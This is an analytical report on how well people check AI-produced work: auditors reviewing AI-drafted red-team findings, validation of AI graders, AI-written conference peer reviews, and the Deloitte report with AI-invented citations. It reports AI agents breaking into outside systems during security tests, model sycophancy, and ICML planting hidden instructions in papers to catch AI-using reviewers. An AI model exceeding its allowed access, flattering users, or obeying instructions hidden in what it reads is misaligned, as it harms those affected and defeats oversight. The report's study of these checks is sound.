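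The ten edited reports don't show how many faulty drafts the auditors missed. If 6% of the 160 drafts contained errors, the auditors could have corrected every one. If 30% did, at least 38 of those 48 drafts went into the record uncorrected.

The researchers would have needed drafts with known errors to tell careful acceptance from careless acceptance. They could have altered a random quarter of the drafts so that each one described a claim the shopping assistant never made, or left out the assistant's most serious failure. They could then have calculated the auditors' recall and false alarm rate. If auditors corrected 20 of 40 altered drafts, estimated recall would be 50%, give or take about 15 percentage points. That is imprecise, but it would easily distinguish auditors who read the drafts from those who didn't.

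*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing people who verify AI-produced labels by inserting randomly reversed labels, and rewarding them for finding errors.

The study by Park and colleagues also can't show whether auditors check an AI's draft less closely than a person's, because nobody received a draft written by a person. Students might have accepted a classmate's draft just as readily.

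The study's other numbers suggest that the records were unreliable. To measure success, the researchers used each auditor's notes and final report to determine whether the auditor had concluded that the shopping assistant failed. They counted 51 such failures in the 310 tests with AI help, although the detector had flagged 275 tests. If the auditors' conclusions were right, at most 19% of the flags were correct. Yet the auditors had recorded the same type of failure as the detector for 264 tests, so a matching type can't have meant that they agreed there was a failure.

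The unedited drafts are just as puzzling. Only 35 tests went unflagged, so the detector had flagged the conversations behind at least 115 of the 150 unedited drafts. At most 51 of those conversations could have counted as failures. In the other 64 or more, the draft may have described good behaviour despite the flag, the auditor's notes may have contradicted the draft, or the researchers' method may have misread the auditor's conclusion.

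Park and colleagues used another AI, GPT-5.2, to extract each auditor's conclusion, and instructed it not to judge the conversation itself. But the report generator had usually written the final report's text from the detector's verdict. So some conclusions recorded as human may be GPT-5.2's reading of text that another AI wrote.

This makes the study's main result harder to interpret. On average, 4.0% of an auditor's tests exposed a failure without AI help, compared with 14.2% with it. The agents may have helped auditors design better tests, or made them more willing to call a reply a failure. Park and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help.

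### What the people who received the findings wanted

Park and colleagues then interviewed four practitioners whose work includes testing AI systems or acting on the results. The practitioners looked at several of the students' audit records and at a dashboard where a fourth AI agent had grouped all the findings.

The practitioners wanted to know what the audit had covered. Ten failures would be alarming in 20 tests but less so in 500, and a category may show no failures because nobody tested it. The dashboard included unsuccessful tests for this reason, but one practitioner wanted to see each category's success rate there without opening the individual records. Another asked who had taken part in the audit and what the broad label "safety" included.

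They also wanted to repeat the tests. To check whether a fix worked, a team has to send the same requests under the same conditions. The team needs the full conversation and the reason for calling the result a failure, not just a well-written paragraph about it.

A record of how each finding was produced would help recipients decide how far to trust it. Park and colleagues recommend recording which parts an agent wrote, what the auditor accepted or changed, and which versions of the agents and the tested system were used. The dashboard already showed both opinions when the auditor and the detector disagreed. A note that the auditor had submitted a draft unedited would help recipients decide which reports to check against the transcripts, though it wouldn't prove that the draft was wrong.

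Finally, the practitioners wanted evidence about the auditing agents. They asked when the scenario generator's strategies had last been updated, and one worried that its tests would "converge upon averages". Another said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents" (red teaming means testing a system by attacking it). Without evidence about these agents, a team can't tell whether reported failures fell because the shopping assistant improved or because a new version of the detector is missing more of them.

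All four practitioners worked at or with the same online marketplace, so other organisations may have different priorities. The four disagreed about which findings to look at first. One, for example, would start with the most serious, and another with the most common type. Sorting by severity is risky here because auditors' ratings matched the detector's so often that a practitioner might mostly be following the detector's priorities, even though a person had submitted every rating. The interviews didn't test whether any of the extra information would help people find errors in the reports.

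### How evaluators check AI graders

Researchers who test AI models often use another AI to grade the answers. An AI grader can be badly wrong about a system built with its help. Dietz and colleagues showed this with search systems, scored from 0 to 1 on how well they ranked their results. They used an AI grader to reorder each system's results, then had the same grader score them. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with the AI grader but between 0.68 and 0.72 when humans judged the results.

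Researchers therefore ask people to check a sample of the AI's verdicts. Seeing those verdicts first can strongly influence people's own judgments. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label excerpts from community discussions by theme. Some worked alone, while others saw suggestions from an AI. Those who saw suggestions adopted them so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. Scoring the AI against these labels significantly raised its measured performance, although the AI itself was no better.

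The people who saw suggestions were also more confident, but they were no faster. On the main set of excerpts, they averaged between 66 and 91 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for people working alone. They probably spent part of the extra time answering a question about how useful the suggestions were. People found the suggestions about as helpful whether or not they were told that an AI had made them. Many excerpts had more than one reasonable label, so accepting a suggestion was not necessarily a mistake, but labels chosen after seeing the suggestions could no longer serve as an independent check on the AI.

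Several recent papers avoid this problem by having people label a sample without seeing the AI's verdicts. *ShellBench* (2026) did this in a test of AI agents on everyday tasks, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) did it in a study of sycophancy, where models agree with users when they shouldn't. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled responses that an AI had graded as safe or unsafe. The table compares the AI graders' verdicts with the people's labels.

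| | Verdicts compared | Overall agreement | Flagged failures that people confirmed | Failures the AI missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ShellBench* | 278 | 90% | 80% | 16% |
| *From Preference Data to Personalization* | 299 | 92% | 85% | 0% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 87% | 94% | about 13% |

The graders agree with people at similar overall rates in all three papers, but they make different mistakes. The sycophancy grader disagreed with people 24 times, always by raising a false alarm. The grader in *Safe in the Future* raised few false alarms but missed more failures. That paper reports a miss rate of 9.6%, apparently because it divides the 26 missed failures by all 270 responses. Dividing by the roughly 195 responses that people judged unsafe gives about 13%.

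These differences affect what people need to check. A team that sends only flagged items to human reviewers can correct false alarms, but its reviewers will never see the failures the grader missed. Even the share of false alarms can vary within one test. On *ShellBench*'s safety criteria, people confirmed only 10 of the grader's 17 failure verdicts, but 81 of its 84 passes. Because there were so few failure verdicts, the true share that are correct could be anywhere from about 36% to 78%.

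People disagree with each other when they label responses, so it isn't realistic to expect an AI grader to agree with them perfectly. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six people label AI responses and found that the AI grader agreed with them 86.7% of the time, while pairs of people agreed 88.9% of the time. A grader that matches people about as often as they match each other may be as good as the labels allow. This comparison requires more than one human rater. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) had only one, whose labels matched the AI's on 72 of 105 responses, or 69%. That figure doesn't show how many of the 33 disagreements were the AI's mistakes.

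The way researchers handle disagreements can also make an AI grader look more accurate than it is. *DailySafe* (2026) reports that an AI grader matched manually verified safety judgements in 269 of 300 conversations, after people had inspected the disagreements case by case. If people revise their judgements only where they disagreed with the AI, agreement can only rise. They would also need to re-examine some of the cases where they agreed with it, since both could have made the same mistake.

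When researchers compare many graders on a small sample, the top grader has probably had some luck, so it will tend to agree with people less often on new transcripts. For example, according to Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess*, Anthropic validated its automated testing tool Bloom by comparing 11 AI graders with human labels on 40 transcripts.

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) argues that people who verify an AI's proposals tend to anchor on them, while people who label complex material unaided may struggle to apply the criteria and may change their standards as they go. It proposes that people write the criteria first and leave the AI to apply them. This would keep the AI from influencing what counts as a failure, but the AI could still misapply a good criterion, so someone would have to check a sample of its verdicts.

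### When there is too much to check

The students could have read every transcript in a few minutes, but professional investigators often can't. When Anthropic audited OpenAI's models in 2025, it used an agent based on its own model, Claude, to produce thousands of simulated conversations. Its staff assessed the results using summaries written by Claude and manual review.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually frank about the limits of checking AI-drafted findings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was investigating how OpenAI's agents came to hack another company. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages.

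The investigators were experts who knew the agents were unreliable, and they tried to spot-check this work. But the transcripts and the agents' reports were both hard to interpret, and the reports often did not highlight the most important findings. METR says the investigators had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent". The investigators took some time to catch several of the agents' errors, and METR expects that others remain.

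Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during security tests, and reported three incidents in July 2026. Based on the models' written reasoning, it also stated that they had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After further analysis, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims based on a model's stated beliefs.

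The first search had also missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review found no other incidents as serious. Carefully checking the three original findings would not have revealed the fourth incident.

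## Conference committees reading AI-written peer reviews

A peer review is an expert's evaluation report on a research paper. It describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses, usually with a score, to help a journal or conference decide whether to publish it. Conferences are a main place to publish in computer science, and they need more and more reviewers. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, received 24,661 papers in 2026, almost four times as many as in 2023 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026).

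In peer review, the reviewer writes the report and other people check it. Authors can answer the criticisms in writing, reviewers can read and debate each other's reports, and a senior researcher called an area chair weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Authors know the paper best but have little reason to dispute undeserved praise. Area chairs are more impartial, but ICML had only one for about every 14 papers.

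Human peer reviewers also miss a lot. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews identified a flaw that researchers had planted in a paper.

### An AI review for every paper

The largest test of how people receive AI-written peer reviews took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. All 22,977 papers in full review received one review labelled as AI-written, alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI review gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer.

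The organisers' system used OpenAI's GPT-5 and examined each paper in five stages, covering its central argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could search the web for related work and run code to test the mathematics. It then drafted a review, compared the draft with the paper and revised the review. Reviewing the whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

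Before releasing the reviews, the organisers used a second AI model to check for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identities, and people read the reviews it flagged. The organisers did not give this model the papers, so it could not detect false statements about them. They also checked 1,356 citations in 100 reviews and found only one real mistake, a wrong venue. Authors and committee members still had to judge most of the technical criticism themselves.

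In a separate test, the system caught 64% of 783 errors that an AI had planted in published papers, compared with 43% for a single prompt. The system caught 76% of errors in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. The stage devoted to significance had caught 53% of them, so some problems that the system found never reached the final review. The test did not measure how often the system criticised something that was right.

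### Liking a review, checking it and being persuaded

The organisers received 5,834 survey responses, of which 2,009 concerned AI reviews. Ordinary committee members, who write the human reviews, gave 1,305 of these and authors gave 575. Only 12 came from area chairs, who have the most influence over decisions, so the survey provides almost no evidence about their views.

Respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews led by 0.67 for identifying technical errors and by 0.61 for raising points the respondent hadn't considered. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues, make technical errors of their own and offer wrong or unhelpful suggestions.

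These overall gaps are hard to interpret because authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rate all reviews more harshly than committee members do, pooling the two groups makes the AI reviews look better by comparison. Biswas and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing the ratings separately for each group, and found a weaker preference for AI reviews among committee members.

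| Statement about the AI review | Who answered | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was useful | Everyone | 53.9% | 20.2% |
| It found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching | Committee | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It overlooked points a human would probably have caught | Committee | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | Committee | 13.8% | 55.6% |
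| It raised important points that the human reviews omitted | Authors | 34.4% | 37.6% |

People can like a review without checking it. The survey had no question about whether respondents had compared the AI's claims with the paper, and a long, detailed review can look thorough to someone who hasn't. In a 2022 experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information.

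The 49.4% who thought the AI had overlooked something are better evidence of scrutiny, because noticing an omission usually requires knowing the paper. But some of them may have been expressing a general opinion of AI.

The 13.8% figure is about persuasion, and it could result from either careful or careless reading. A committee member might report no change because they ignored the AI review, had already found the same problems, or checked its new points and considered them minor. People also misjudge what influences them, as the managers seem to have done when they overestimated the effect of the source label.

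Since every paper received an AI review, there was no comparison group, and the pilot can't show whether the AI reviews changed any decisions.

### Scores and decisions at ICLR

ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, permitted reviewers to use AI. Software from the company Pangram classified 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated. Unlike the reviews at AAAI, these had scores and no official AI label, and people submitted them as their own.

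Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested how well the scores predicted which papers the conference accepted. They measured this with the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one.

| Reviews the paper received | Papers | AUC, human scores | AUC, AI scores | AUC, all scores |
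|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one human and one AI | 8,015 | 0.822 | 0.710 | 0.884 |
| At least two human and two AI | 1,850 | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.879 |

People wrote some of the "human" reviews with AI help. Baumann and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that AI scores are less informative, but much of it may reflect the number of reviews. Papers at ICLR had about four reviews each, so a paper in the larger group would typically have had three human reviews and one AI review. The average of three human scores is less noisy than a single AI score, and those three scores make up three-quarters of the overall average that a chair sees.

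Suppose a paper has three human reviews and one AI review, all equally informative, and the chair treats them equally. Suppose also that any two scores correlate at 0.18, as pairs of human scores did at ICLR. The average of the three human scores would then correlate at 0.92 with the average of all four, while the AI score would correlate at only 0.62. The human average would predict the decision much better, even though nobody had discounted the AI review and nothing was wrong with it.

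Requiring at least two reviews of each kind largely removes this advantage, and the gap shrinks from 0.112 to 0.047. This suggests that the number of reviews accounts for a good part of the original gap, though the papers in the smaller group may differ in other ways. The remaining gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Chairs may have produced this remaining gap by discounting reviews that looked AI-written. To do that, they would have had to recognise such reviews. The police supervisors couldn't recognise AI-assisted reports, though a fully AI-generated review may be easier to spot. If chairs did discount these reviews, they probably didn't ignore them, because adding the AI scores to the human ones raised the AUC from 0.822 to 0.884. The AUC may also have risen because the AI scores reflected qualities of the papers that chairs noticed for themselves.

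The AI reviews may also have contained less information. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, had AI models write complete reviews of conference papers and found that the ratings fell in a narrow range and did little to separate good papers from bad ones. Such ratings could lower the AUC, whereas uniform leniency could not, because adding a point to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. People who used AI to help with their reviews showed much less of this leniency than the AI alone.

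Some of Baumann and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They had two AI models review 60 ICLR papers, and the scores from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 correlated with human scores at 0.26, while those from Anthropic's Claude correlated at 0.12. The correlation between two human reviewers of the same papers was only 0.14, so a human score predicted another human's score no better than GPT-5.1's did.

The acceptance decisions also cannot show whether AI scores are less informative, because the chairs saw the scores before making their recommendations. A better test would compare the scores with the opinions of experts who had read the papers but none of the reviews.

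### Reviews that authors accused of being AI-written

Authors have a strong incentive to find mistakes in a critical review. Baumann and colleagues searched 159,775 author comments from ICLR 2026 and found 58 cases in which authors accused a specific review of being AI-generated. Pangram had classified 50 of the 58 as fully AI-generated and only two as fully human-written.

Many of the authors in those 50 cases gave concrete evidence, such as references that did not exist, and one reviewer admitted using ChatGPT. In the other eight cases, the authors had only vague suspicions. Looking up a reference is real scrutiny, and finding that it doesn't exist exposes an error whether a person or an AI wrote the review.

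The 50 confirmed accusations cover only about 3 in every 1,000 reviews that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated. This share does not measure how many AI reviews authors can recognise, because some authors may have kept quiet to avoid antagonising someone who was still scoring their paper, and few would complain about a favourable review. The 58 cases are probably those where authors felt most certain or most aggrieved.

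Organisers find it hard to detect AI use too. At ICML 2026, one policy banned some reviewers from using AI. The organisers hid instructions in those reviewers' copies of the papers, telling any AI that read the file to include two specific phrases in its output. This caught about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, and the conference rejected 497 papers by reviewers who had broken the rule. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used AI anyway.

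### What happened when ICML permitted AI help

ICML also ran a randomised trial, which avoids some of the problems with the ICLR data. It randomly assigned reviewers who were willing to work under either policy to either the ban or a policy that let them use AI to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. Kim and colleagues compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers and found that average scores differed by 0.002 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

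This is good evidence that the choice of policy hardly mattered, but weaker evidence about AI-written reviews, because the policies changed behaviour less than the organisers intended. In a sample, Pangram classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. The policy therefore changed only about 13 reviews in every 100. The 95% interval for its effect on scores runs from −0.067 to 0.071. If the policy affected scores only through those 13 reviews, dividing by 0.128 gives the possible effect of AI involvement:

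−0.067 ÷ 0.128 ≈ −0.52

0.071 ÷ 0.128 ≈ 0.55

AI involvement could therefore have raised or lowered a score by about half a point without this trial detecting it.

In a separate comparison, ICML randomly moved some papers from the permissive policy to the ban. Chairs rated the reviews of papers that stayed under the permissive policy slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. These reviews were about 7% longer, and adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings. When Kim and colleagues compared the two groups' reviews of the same papers, the chairs' ratings were almost identical. The small preference may therefore have been due more to length than to the quality of the criticism.

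### Four people and one AI critique

The AAAI reviews supplemented human judgement, but a conference could also ask people to base their scores on an AI's critique. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, using one paper that ICLR had rejected in 2025. ChatGPT wrote a critique without a score. Four people then each rated the paper from this critique: two AI security researchers, a machine-learning researcher and a PhD student. They could consult the paper, but only two did.

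| | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original ICLR reviewers | 3, 6, 6, 8 | 5.75 |
| People who shared the AI critique | 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5.25 |

On ICLR's scale, a 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and a 6 is just above it. The original scores ranged from clear rejection to clear acceptance, while those based on the AI critique were all borderline. Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique's long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored everyone's scores near the middle.

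The explanation is plausible, but four people are too few to establish it. If the critique had no effect, the scores in the "AI critique" group would amount to a random four of the eight. That group would miss both the 3 and the 8, leaving only 5s and 6s, in 15 of the 70 possible splits, or 21% of the time.

Even this calculation overstates the evidence for anchoring, because Wang and colleagues chose the paper partly for the strong disagreement among its original reviewers. Four new people would probably have disagreed less even without an AI critique, just as a student picked for an unusually bad exam result will usually do better next time. The two groups also differed in expertise and in how much of the paper they had read. The other main problem is that the study tested only one critique of one paper, which adding 100 more people would not fix.

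All four people found the task easier than an ordinary review. Three thought it improved the quality of their work, while the fourth, one of the two who had consulted the paper, thought it reduced the quality. An experienced area chair who considered the results recommended rejection, as ICLR had done, but this is little evidence that the scores were right because leading conferences reject most papers. At ICML in 2026, 73% of submissions were rejected or withdrawn.

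ChatGPT gave the paper an 8 based on its own critique and found no faults in that critique. The same text led to both a 5 and an 8, so the wording alone didn't determine the score. The human raters must have added some judgement of their own, even if the critique limited what they could base it on.

### How a shared draft produces agreement

Conferences ask several people to review a paper because their mistakes partly cancel out. One may be too harsh about the mathematics and another too generous about the experiments. A shared AI draft can't be corrected this way, because it gives everyone some of the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove. If the draft overlooks a paper's main contribution, four people who rely on it may all give a 5 to a paper that deserves an 8. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the two people who never opened the paper had little chance of correcting such an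 omission.

A standard formula shows how much information is lost. If n reviewers make errors of similar size, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of a smaller number of independent reviewers:

equivalent independent reviewers = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With four reviewers and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 4 ÷ 2.5, or 1.6. With 100 reviewers it gives just under 2, so recruiting more people to read the same draft soon adds almost nothing. The 0.5 is an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation among people who read the same AI-written peer review.

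When a paper receives scores of 3, 6, 6 and 8, a conscientious area chair will check whether a reviewer misunderstood it. The chair could easily see no need to investigate scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6, although they may contain less independent evidence if the reviewers began with the same AI-written draft. In that case, comparing two reviewers' lists of errors is also a poor way to estimate how many errors both missed.

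Reviewers could lose some independence even if each asks an AI for a separate draft. In Baumann and colleagues' test on 60 papers, scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude correlated at 0.49, compared with 0.14 for two human reviewers. The models may share biases, or they may apply their standards more consistently than people do. If the models and the human reviewers were all measuring the same quality, with unrelated errors, an AI score and a human score should correlate at about √(0.49 × 0.14), or 0.26. GPT-5.1 matched this figure and Claude fell short of it, so the scores give only a hint of shared bias, and 60 papers are too few to confirm it.

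The AI reviews of the same paper were also worded more alike than the human reviews, and the difference grew when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions. But they used one prompt for both models, which would make the wording more alike, and reviews with similar wording can still make different criticisms.

NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, designed an experiment for 2026 that could provide better evidence. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without AI, to use an AI freely, or to use one with more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which kind of help each reviewer had. Comparing reviewers' scores within each group could show whether AI help makes them agree more. The organisers would need papers with known errors to find out whether it also makes them more accurate.

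## The Deloitte assurance report with invented references

Some authors at ICLR showed that a review was AI-written by looking up its references and finding that they didn't exist. In August 2025 an Australian academic exposed a government report in the same way. Deloitte, which wrote the report, and the department that paid for it had both missed the false references.

The report concerned the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system Australia uses to penalise welfare recipients who don't meet requirements such as looking for work. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to check whether the system's computer code followed the law and the department's policies. Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* reports a price of A$440,000 (US$290,000). The 237-page report, which the department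 published in July 2025, cited books and articles that do not exist and quoted a federal judge's ruling in words the ruling does not contain.

Deloitte called the work an assurance review. But in an earlier document from the same project, *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), the firm warned that the work was advisory and did not follow Australia's auditing and assurance standards.

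A single case can show how review fails but not how often, because the public never hears about the invented references that reviewers remove before publication. Nobody has compared this report's footnotes with those in similar reports written without AI, so the case also can't show that people check AI-written work less closely.

### How the errors got in

Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance later released. The client had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code. Near the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used generative AI for two jobs they regarded as publishing tasks. One was to shorten a summary of a court case brought by Deanna Amato, who had challenged a debt raised under an automated welfare scheme known as robodebt. For the other, staff gave the AI their source list and draft citations, and told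 it to complete and format the citations according to a style guide.

Using a language model to format citations can introduce false information. Completing a citation means supplying facts such as a title, a year or a page number, and the model can produce plausible ones whether or not they are true. The report cited one nonexistent book in six footnotes, each with different, precise page numbers that made it look as if someone had opened the book.

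### Deloitte's own review

In a letter that the head of the department tabled in the Senate, Deloitte said the whole team had been trained on the importance of checking AI output against source materials (Deloitte, 2025). It said staff did review the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In October, however, the firm's chief executive apologised to the client and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion".

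Both statements can be true if someone checked the output less thoroughly than the firm's policy required. Deloitte has not said who checked it, how long the check took or how many errors it caught, so nobody outside the firm can calculate the review's recall. It is also unclear whether everyone who reviewed the finished draft knew that an AI had completed the citations. Without that information, we can't attribute the missed errors to automation bias, because a hurried reviewer might also have missed them in a colleague's footnotes.

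### The client's check

The client checked some of the footnotes before accepting the report. An official sent Deloitte a list of 12 "initial formatting issues" in an email of 1 July 2025, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations has released. Nine were about broken links and three about page numbers. The department had until the end of the next day to send any other comments, and Deloitte was to deliver the final version two days after that.

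Whoever made this list tested links carefully enough to notice stray spaces in web addresses. But the invented books and articles had no links, so testing links could not have exposed them. The email doesn't show whether anyone else at the department read the footnotes for their content.

The officials knew that Deloitte had used AI on the code, but the firm had not told them about the citations. They were in a similar position to the police supervisors who approved reports without knowing which ones used AI.

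### The reader who noticed

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book about the agency that pays welfare benefits. Burton Crawford is a professor of public and constitutional law, and the title seemed outside that field. "I'd never heard of the book and it sounded preposterous," Rudge told the Associated Press. He found up to 20 errors in the report and alerted the media.

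A reader without Rudge's knowledge would have had little reason to doubt that title, but a suspicious reader can easily check a reference. The Australian Financial Review reported that Burton Crawford had confirmed the book did not exist. The court ruling was also public. Deloitte's report attributed a quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's orders, which contain no such paragraphs. It also misspelled the judge's name and, in three places, gave the case a citation that belongs to an unrelated migration case.

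Deloitte or its client could have found the problem without any expertise by looking up a random sample of references. The department later listed about 140 entries from the footnotes, and Deloitte had conceded errors in 11 of them on the day the journalist first asked. A random sample of 30 entries would have had about a 94% chance of including at least one of those 11.

The web addresses in two other footnotes ended in stray text such as "dewr.gov.au+2", which resembles the labels ChatGPT attaches to web sources. Nobody has publicly established how this text got into the report.

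Rudge's success doesn't show that public reading is a dependable safeguard. The report had been online for several weeks by then, and other readers may have passed over the same footnotes.

### Corrections that needed correcting

Deloitte replied to the journalist's first questions within hours. In its proposed press statement, it said that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources", and it assured the department that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist asked about the court quotation. Deloitte then reviewed the report more widely and found further errors, including in its summary of the case in the body of the report.

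The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a corrected version on 3 October. Less than two weeks later, Karp's *Deloitte AI Scandal* (2025) reported that this version contained new citation errors. The department replaced that version in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

The department's list of references shows how difficult this work is, even for people who know that a document contains errors. Officials marked about a third of the entries for review. Many of these had only small faults, such as a wrong year, but officials could not find the source for about 20. One entry gave the wrong number for a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The same mistake appeared in five footnotes. Officials flagged three and marked the other two "Accurate".

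The corrected report also disclosed the use of an AI tool, but only the agreed one for analysing code. It didn't mention the tools that had produced the false citations, so a reader could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the disclosed tool had caused the errors.

The client was slow to learn the cause too. In a letter of 8 September, released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, a deputy secretary objected that Deloitte had never told the department that AI was responsible for the errors, although Deloitte had told the finance department that it had. The deputy secretary also demanded the return of the final instalment. Deloitte repaid A$97,587, or about 22% of the price. (Some later accounts give a much larger refund, apparently because they confuse it with the price of the whole contract.)

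### Whether the findings survived

Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations, and the department agreed that the substance was unchanged. This is plausible for the findings about computer code, because whether the code follows a rule does not depend on whether a cited law book exists. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework* lists academic literature as only one of several kinds of evidence. Deloitte also examined the IT system and policy documents, interviewed staff and compared the system with similar programmes.

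The legal and policy arguments are more doubtful, because Deloitte kept the claims and looked for other sources to support them. The table shows the replacement sources Deloitte proposed on the day of the first enquiry.

| Source in the original report | Problem | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Burton Crawford's book on welfare administration (six footnotes) | No such book | A chapter by Burton Crawford and two others on machine-made laws |
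| Burton Crawford's book on administrative discretion | No such book | A book on executive power that Burton Crawford co-edited |
| Carolyn Adams's 2012 article on lessons from social security | No such article | Adams's 2014 article on the information commissioner's office, plus an article by two other authors |
| Terry Carney's 2024 article on automating compliance (three entries) | Wrong title | Carney's article on automation and conditions for welfare, in the same journal issue |

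A formatting error could explain the last row, since the author, year and journal issue all match, but it doesn't easily explain the third, where the replacement has a different subject, journal and year. Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report* quotes Rudge's argument that the original claim therefore "wasn't based on any one particular evidentiary source". Two academics also told Karp's newspaper that the new citations of their work had questionable relevance. A claim with a false source can still be true, but the reader then has no evidence for it beyond Deloitte's assertion.

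Rudge considered the invented court quotation more serious than the nonexistent books because the report was effectively an audit of whether the department was obeying the law. An error about what a court had said could have misled the government about its legal duties.

Deloitte cited the Carney article in support of building the welfare system from flexible modules. The journalist objected that the article argues against imposing excessive conditions on recipients. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic", because modules would make it easier to treat complicated cases individually. Someone has to read the article to judge who is right, because the department's list of references records whether each source exists and has the right details, but not whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

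No outsider has been able to settle the wider dispute. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed the review that reaffirmed the findings, and some of the evidence, such as interview records, is not public. Rudge could expose the false references because anyone can look up a book, but a reader like Rudge would have had no way to tell if Deloitte had misreported an interview.

### What changed afterwards

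Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a copy of an Australian Financial Review story, reports that the partner responsible was leaving the firm. The head of the employment department told senators that she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to check the AI's output. The finance department wrote to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask about the quality of the firm's work. In December 2025 the department was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

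New contract templates from the Department of Finance let agencies refuse the use of AI. If an agency consents, the supplier may use only approved systems, and must check the quality of their output and keep detailed records of their use. The requirement to check output would probably have made little difference here, since Deloitte's staff had already been trained to do so. The records could be more useful. If they showed which AI tool had produced each passage, the client would know to check the citations.

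### Other reports with invented sources

Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem with a health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, which cost just under C$1.6 million. Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services* reports that the plan contained at least four nonexistent citations. The plan dates from May 2025 and a news outlet exposed the false citations in November, so they went unreported for about six months, compared with about seven weeks in Australia. How long such errors go unreported may depend largely on when someone able to spot them reads the document.

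Systematic checks can find invented references without such a reader. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, examined a report by the accounting firm EY in Canada and found that 16 of its 27 citations were to nonexistent sources. EY withdrew the report, according to Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors*. TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI* describes GPTZero's finding that only five of the 45 citations in a KPMG report on AI agents pointed accurately to real sources. GPTZero benefits from publicity about such errors, but anyone can check its results by looking up the citations.

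Invented references are harder to find when most of the others are correct. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* reports that 26 of the 492 footnotes in a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency were incorrect. A random check of 30 footnotes would have missed all 26 about one time in five. In South Africa, at least six of the 67 sources in a draft national AI policy were invented, and the government withdrew the whole document instead of replacing the references.

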